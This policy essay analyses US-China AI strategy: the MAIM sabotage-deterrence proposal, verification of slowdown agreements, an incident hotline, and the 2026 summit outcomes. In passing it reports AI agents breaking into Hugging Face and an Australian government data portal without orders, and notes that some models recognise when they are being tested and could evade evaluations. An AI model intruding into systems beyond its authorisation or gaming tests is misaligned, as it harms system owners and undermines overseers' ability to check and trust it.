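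*Superintelligence Strategy* acknowledges that deterrence through the threat of sabotage would need to be maintained. It says each side should make clear how it would escalate, governments should keep large numbers of advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes, and data centres should be far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. States would also need to distinguish attempts to build superintelligence from AI that only serves customers. The threat of sabotage would give them leverage to demand inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site is complying.

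Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to agree not to fortify data centres. They base this on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. They intend the standoff to give states time to develop better ways of checking on each other before anyone builds more powerful AI, rather than to last for decades.

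Delaney separates the forecast that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should. He divides the forecast into three claims, with China as the potential attacker, and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the US has superintelligence | 70% | Chinese leaders may find the idea too speculative, or trust their nuclear weapons |
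| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% | China may fear retaliation or expect to catch up |
| The US backs down | 60% | American leaders may think China is bluffing or refuse to look weak |

Multiplying the three gives him about a 25% chance that MAIM works as its authors expect. The same numbers give about a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. Many of those attacks might be cyberattacks, and refusing to back down need not lead to war. Even so, 17% is a very high chance of a confrontation between nuclear powers, and hard to reconcile with Burdette and Demelash's judgement unless most such confrontations stay well short of war.

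There is little sign that MAIM already restrains anyone. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* observes that neither government seems to be thinking in these terms. Hendrycks and colleagues say that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" are already under way. If their theory described the present, Beijing should be trying to stop those projects or at least threatening to. It might be sabotaging them secretly, but secret sabotage can't deter people who don't know about it.

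### When to attack, and what to attack

AI progress has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* and several other responses make this a central objection. Delaney describes how the United States could add computing power in steps too small for any one to seem worth a war. Even the point at which AI begins to improve itself is not clear-cut.

Delaney, who draws partly on a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, gives two answers. First, vague threats can still deter. Russia, for example, would probably send more aircraft into NATO airspace if it were sure nobody would shoot them down. Second, a state can show what it won't tolerate as the crisis unfolds, starting with minor sabotage and leaving time to negotiate before it escalates. Both answers are reasonable if the crisis develops over a year or more. In a takeoff that lasts a few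 months, the state might have to skip some of these steps.

Sabotage would also have to be recognisable as a warning. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese laboratory without orders, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing could easily mistake the accident for the first step in a deliberate escalation.

Preventive attack would require very good intelligence about rival projects. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a rival makes a secret bid for superintelligence, and that spies detect 90% of real bids but raise a false alarm in 5% of years without one. Only about 27% of alarms would be real, so a government that attacked on every alarm would usually be attacking a rival that had made no such bid.

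Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) press this objection further in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the proposal. By Mazarr's account, they expect each country to watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, creating what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also think the threat isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that computing power is still very concentrated. Both arguments may be right, but for different aims. A few successful attacks might interrupt the largest training run, but stopping a determined country from starting another would require disabling many more sites.

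Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that data centres may become much harder to hack as governments protect them and AI finds and repairs their weaknesses. They note that even states at war have carried out few cyberattacks with severe effects. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working, a state that wants to stop its rival has to threaten missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues' hope that physical attacks will be unnecessary therefore depends on cyber defence staying weak.

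No strike can destroy knowledge of how to train AI more efficiently. If algorithms keep improving at the recent rate of about threefold a year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. Better chips would reduce the number further. A project that small would be far easier to hide. But attacks on large data centres would slow the research that makes training more efficient. If efficiency improved only 1.5-fold a year, the rate estimated for small-scale training, the same run would still need about 20,000 chips after four years.

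Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that deterrence could delay frontier AI but not halt it permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer, since they expect AI-assisted inspections to help once powerful AI no longer needs huge data centres. But those inspections would need the rival's cooperation, and a small hidden project would be the hardest to cover.

### Who has to believe in the threat

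*On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* points out that deterrence works only if each side knows what the other believes, so even a genuine threat can fail if its target doesn't believe it. To be deterred, American leaders would have to believe that superintelligence was possible, that China believed it too, and that China would escalate until it either stopped the project or started a total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it judged, correctly, that nobody would go far enough to prevent it.

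MAIM can deter only if leaders believe that AGI brings dominance, because otherwise they have no reason to sabotage each other. That belief gives them a reason to hold back for fear of sabotage, but also a strong reason to race in secret. Trying to spread it to strengthen deterrence could therefore start the race that MAIM is supposed to prevent.

The popular account that the Lowy Institute published goes further and says that the huge prize for coming first destroys deterrence, because each side would rather launch an unsafe AGI than let the other launch first. That is true only if a state can finish before its rival disables the project, and MAIM assumes that it can't. But if a state did finish, its AI might be able to block an attack. States that understood this would want either to finish quickly or to attack early, and either would make deterrence less stable.

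Other countries could upset the balance too. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia has little hope of competing. An agreement between the United States and China about when to attack would not bind Russia.

Deterrence might still reduce the risk of losing control of AI by giving researchers more time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take that benefit seriously but worry that states in a long standoff would train their best AI to prevail over an enemy, which could encourage the AI to seek power. They are unsure whether the overall effect would be good or bad, and whether deterrence carries a higher risk of nuclear war than a race does.

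### Protecting data centres or leaving them exposed

Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The superpowers kept the peace because each could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by striking first. Under MAIM, a state keeps the peace by threatening to strike first. In a nuclear crisis, a state with secure weapons can wait for better information and still retaliate later, but a state that relies on MAIM may lose its chance to strike if it waits.

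His alternative, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", starts with formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI. The United States would also watch its rivals closely, keep its own AI competitive, and protect data centres and the rest of society against attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience first. Its goal is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

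These strategies give opposite advice about data centres. Clark reports that Burdette and Demelash want countries to disperse and harden their data centres so that nobody is tempted to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues want large projects to stay vulnerable. Delaney thinks supporters of MAIM should even avoid the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what a project is doing and stop it without missiles. That advice conflicts with the strong case for protecting model weights from theft.

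Mazarr expects a gradual takeoff, and his approach fits one. If AI advances unevenly over many years, neither side faces sudden defeat, and threatening sabotage adds danger for little benefit. In a fast takeoff, resilience could stop a Chinese attack from starting a war, but it would also protect an American project that was about to lose control of its AI.

A promise not to attack is also subject to the commitment problem, since a state could break it as soon as it felt threatened. Dispersing and hardening data centres doesn't require the same trust, but it takes years, so a government would have to start before it knew how fast takeoff would be.

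## Agreements between rivals and a shared slower pace

A promise to slow down has the same weakness as a promise not to attack, because either side could break it once that seemed worthwhile. Rivals still make agreements when keeping them serves both sides better than breaking them. That can be true even for governments that accept all the premises of the race argument.

Suppose the United States has a 75% chance of reaching AGI first and China has a 25% chance, but in an all-out race the winner has a 30% chance of losing control of it. The United States then has a 52.5% chance of ending up with AGI that it controls, and China has a 17.5% chance. If an agreement slowed both countries equally and cut the risk of losing control to 10%, those chances would rise to 67.5% and 22.5%. Both would gain, even if neither trusted the other and the winner still took everything.

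They could also bargain over each country's chance of coming first. With the risk at 10%, the agreement is better than racing for the United States as long as its chance stays above about 58%, and better for China as long as the American chance stays below about 81%. So the United States could keep its lead, and perhaps lengthen it a little, but China should refuse terms that raised the American chance to 85%. If racing added no danger, there would be nothing to bargain over, because whatever helped one country would hurt the other. A deal on these premises therefore requires both governments to believe that racing adds danger.

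Even a government that won the race to AGI would need a way to verify that its rival wasn't still building it. If the United States built AGI first and kept control of it, China could keep working. A year later, China might have an AI that could disrupt American nuclear command one time in twenty, which would be a threat even if American AI could disrupt China's more reliably. To make its victory last, the United States would have to stop China from ever reaching that level and know that China had stopped. China has the same interest in containing the United States. Developing a verification method now would therefore be useful whether one favors racing or agreeing to slow down.

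### What an agreement has to provide

An agreement that either side might want to break needs a limit on something outsiders can observe, a way to verify that both sides comply, and a penalty for cheating. A short head start in the technology must also be worth little. AI meets each of these conditions only partly.

| Condition | What exists for AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An observable limit | Large data centres and shipments of advanced chips | A way to observe better algorithms, or research that a company does with its own models |
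| Verification | Satellites, spies and tests of released models | Inspections that show what chips are doing without exposing secrets |
| A penalty | The other side can speed up again, withhold supplies or threaten sabotage | Confidence that the penalty would take effect before the cheat finished |
| Little gain from a head start | This holds if takeoff lasts years | Any assurance that takeoff will be slow |

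The number of chips in a data centre is probably the easiest thing to limit, but a fixed limit allows more capable AI as algorithms improve. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, as they have recently, the limit would have to fall by two-thirds a year to hold AI at the same level. Negotiators could instead limit what models can do, but inspectors would then depend on tests. A developer can avoid those tests by hiding a model, and some models can recognise when they are being tested.

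Inspectors need enough access to detect cheating but must not see enough to copy the model. They learn few trade secrets by counting chips and measuring electricity use, but a great many by reading the training code. Spying already provides some verification, so a government that knows a fair amount about its rival's laboratories needs less from formal inspections.

How good inspections need to be depends on how long a secret project must stay hidden, so the same treaty could be quite reliable in a slow takeoff but nearly useless in a fast one. If inspectors have a 20% chance each month of discovering a project, one that needs three months has a 51% chance of finishing undetected, while one that needs a year has only a 7% chance. Deterring the three-month project takes a penalty for getting caught that is slightly larger than the prize for succeeding. For the year-long project, a penalty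 of about 7% of the prize is enough.

Negotiators can't control the speed of takeoff, but they can set the limit far below the level they consider dangerous. A country that cheats then has to make more progress, and hide it for longer, before it reaches that level. The drawbacks are that both countries give up more of AI's benefits and have to agree early, while many leaders still think of superintelligence as science fiction.

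A state can threaten only penalties it isn't already imposing. The United States could threaten to cut off China's supply of chips, but each new control it imposes for other reasons leaves it less to threaten with. China also has leverage. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Either country could hurt the other's economy within weeks, but the damage might come too late to stop a project that was nearly finished.

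### From a telephone line to a halt

The least demanding proposal is for the US and China to tell each other about serious AI incidents, since this doesn't limit what anyone may build. Scholars at Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warn that one country could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face and an Australian government data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche asks in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* how either government would convince the other that a similar intrusion was not an attack.

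A phone call alone might not be convincing, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. The claim would be more believable if the caller shared records of what the agents had done and helped stop them. A history of honest reports about smaller accidents would also help.

Even this modest proposal requires new domestic rules. Technology analyst Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to make their leading AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on when to notify each other, and would probably need to assign technical staff to the job. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks, and thinks anything affecting nuclear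 command should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

A high reporting threshold would keep the channel clear for emergencies, but it would exclude near misses, which are often the best warning of worse accidents. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues for reporting incidents in 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article about the agenda for the two countries' November talks. Without reports, it says, there is no record of cases, so nobody can learn how the risks are developing. It wants rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report.

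Shared safety research requires more of rivals, because each side would have to give something away. Tsinghua CISS suggests starting with how to prevent misuse by terrorists and criminals, particularly in cyberattacks and biology. A country loses nothing by helping its rival stop terrorists from designing a pathogen that could kill people in both countries.

Alignment research is harder to share. If the United States taught Chinese laboratories how to keep control of powerful AI, an uncontrolled Chinese AI would become less likely, but one that obeyed Beijing would become more likely. The exchange should therefore appeal to people who mainly fear loss of control, but not to those who mainly fear Chinese dominance. Many alignment methods also make AI more useful, so the leading country would give up some of its commercial advantage by sharing them.

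Common testing standards would require the two governments to agree on what they are testing for. Yuyuan Tantian wants them to first agree on what counts as a major risk and which model behaviours count as a serious loss of control. Shared definitions would be useful even without a treaty, since an incident channel can't work well if Beijing calls something an emergency and Washington calls it a software fault. But a shared test restrains a developer only if failing it has consequences. Tests before release also miss models a laboratory uses internally.

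A jointly slowed pace needs all the conditions in the table, and it also raises the question of how much computing power each country would have relative to the other. Suppose the United States has ten units of computing power and China has one. If both agree to grow by 50% a year, the American advantage stays tenfold indefinitely. If both agree never to exceed ten units, the United States stops at once while China catches up. Both rules slow frontier AI development, but Washington would prefer the first and Beijing the second. A compromise might let China grow somewhat faster than the United States until the ratio between them reaches a level both could accept.

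A halt to training more powerful models is simpler to define than a shared slower pace, because any very large training run would be a breach and inspectors wouldn't have to measure rates of growth. But a halt makes cheating more tempting, since a country that cheated would advance while the others stood still. Algorithms might also keep improving, and other countries with enough chips would eventually have to join. If the halt covered only training, China could build chip factories and close its hardware gap, which would put it in a better position if the agreement collapsed. The United States would therefore want to know in advance what would end the halt, while China might be content to leave that vague.

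### Pacing the frontier while staying ahead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei tries to combine a slower pace with a lead over China. He proposes first placing outside evaluators in AI labs, then coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and finally cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment.

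This is the least demanding of the three steps, and an evaluator inside a laboratory doesn't slow it down. But the evaluators could make a later slowdown possible. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models, each would want to know that the other was really waiting, and the evaluators already inside could tell them. The arrangement doesn't extend to Chinese laboratories, so it can help stop a race between American companies, but it gives Washington no new information about Beijing.

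Amodei's essay also had support from AI lab employees. ThePrint reported calls for "pacing the frontier" from staff at leading American laboratories, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The Center for American Progress then urged American officials to raise the idea with China in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It hoped that defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research could make it possible to keep humans in control of AI while the two countries kept competing.

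The White House was much less receptive. After his September summit with Xi, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead by at least a year, and perhaps as much as two. He added that a country in the lead doesn't open up its technology to others.

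Trump's estimate of the US lead over China supports slowing down more than it supports refusing to. With a twelve-month lead, the United States could take the six-month delay that Aschenbrenner would accept and still be six months ahead. People who think the lead is large should be more willing to use some of it for safety, unless they think the only use for a lead is to extend it. Chan sees a milder version of this effect in Trump, whose confidence gives him more room to approve talks with China.

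Trump is right that sharing technology could shrink the American lead, but slowing down doesn't require sharing it. The United States could let inspectors count its chips without showing them how its models work. An agreement would still require Washington to reveal more than it does now, and a president who regards all openness as a loss is unlikely to accept that.

Other Americans moved the opposite way in November. Alexandr Wang, who told Trump in 2025 that America had to win the "AI War", is now Meta's chief AI officer. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, he wrote on 22 November that he found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people. He urged AI researchers to leave their "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced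 AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Wang's change of emphasis is notable, but warning about a danger is a much smaller step than delaying Meta's models.

Asia Times (2026) reported that in the months before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. They expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI further. Trump gave almost the same explanation of Beijing's motives. If each side treats a proposal to slow down as proof that the other is afraid of losing, making the proposal encourages the rival to keep going. By late September, Yuyuan Tantian was more hopeful. After speaking to people involved on both sides, it reported that there was an opportunity and that both governments were willing, but that they still had to work out how to proceed.

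Whether the United States can keep its lead and also agree with China on a slower pace depends on what it means to do with the lead. In the example with 75% and 25% odds, China gains from an agreement that keeps the American lead as it is, because the lower risk of disaster makes up for staying behind, but it does not gain if the agreement lets the United States become much stronger. If the United States demands a slower pace while tightening its chip controls, it may be offering to keep its lead as it is while asking for terms that would make it much stronger. If China believes this, it has reason to refuse, even though it fears losing control of AI.

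Whether the United States can keep its lead and still agree with China on a slower pace also depends on how decisive that lead would be. If a lead of a few months would let the United States dominate China, Chinese leaders would be risking their country's independence by agreeing to stay behind. They might agree only if they thought a race was extremely dangerous, or if they had protection they trusted more than an American promise. Nuclear weapons might provide that protection, if Fearon is right about them. If a lead brings only commercial and modest military advantages, China can accept staying behind much more easily, but the United States has less reason to insist on staying ahead.

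Amodei's rule is that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. The rule is easier to apply when the United States slows down alone, because the country can use part of its lead and then speed up again without anyone's consent.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments had tried to discuss AI before, at a May 2024 meeting in Geneva that Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes as a mismatch. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted to politics and trade. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

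The next attempt began inside the trade talks. China's commerce ministry said in September 2026 that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it. Including AI in the trade talks gave the dialogue powerful sponsors and regular meetings, but it also made it easier for either side to use the dialogue as leverage in a tariff dispute. Brookings lists the link to chip export controls among the issues the two sides still need to settle.

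At the Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold another round of talks by November. The Chinese foreign ministry described the purpose as an exchange of views on risks and benefits. The White House statement was similar but used "SI" throughout and said both leaders had agreed on that term. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) lists the summit's other results, on subjects ranging from Iran's nuclear programme to tolls on international waterways.

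Neither government explained how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked whether an "incident" might mean a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint before the September dialogue that Chinese officials doubted whether the United States adequately regulated its most advanced models. Their doubt is reasonable, since American companies had caused the best-known incidents and the U.S. government can't report incidents that those companies don't disclose to it.

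Bessent went somewhat further in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to a Reuters report, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also warned against having illusions about the differences between the countries. An exchange of testing methods could eventually lead to common standards, but Bessent did not say either country would have to adopt the other's tests or hold back a model that failed one.

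Six days later the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit, but announced no major breakthrough. Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). By the Chinese account, the two sides also promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for "strategic stability".

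The most specific result came from Bessent the next day. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he describes the agreement in two ways: humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and no *major* military operation should begin without a human. If a general approves an air campaign and software then chooses each of its 500 targets, the campaign satisfies the second version but breaks the first. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, also raises the question of which military decisions require a human, and notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

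VOA reported that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government had explained how the agreement would work. Compliance with even a detailed text would be hard to verify, because an inspector who sees an officer press a button can't tell whether the officer considered the decision or just accepted the machine's advice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council worries that without clear limits, commanders under pressure in wartime could come to rely on the machine.

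| Step | What either side has promised or said | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | The two governments will have a way to communicate about AI incidents | Which incidents, how soon, and who answers |
| Dialogue | They will discuss risks and benefits | Whether the talks must produce anything |
| Testing methods | Bessent expects an exchange | Whether anyone has to use the tests or act on the results |
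| Military AI | Bessent says humans must stay involved in major operations | Which decisions count, and how anyone would check |
| Human control of AI | Xi says both countries should ensure it | What companies or governments must do |

These steps don't limit chips, training runs or the speed of AI development, and they carry no penalties. Both governments can therefore take part while continuing to race. This makes the steps easy to accept and to abandon, though a working channel would still be valuable in a crisis.

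Further talks were due soon after Shenzhen. The Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網) gave 27 November as the date of the next AI dialogue, but it isn't clear whether the meeting took place. Trump and Xi were also expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He says China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would be satisfied for now if each country explained how it sees the risks and what it could do at home to reduce them.

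American politics could make even that harder. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and quotes an analyst who thinks Trump now has less room to deliver what he promised Xi. The Democrats have signalled they will press for stricter chip controls, which would add to Beijing's suspicions. But Congress could also require American AI companies to report their accidents to the government, a law Triolo thinks the incident channel needs.
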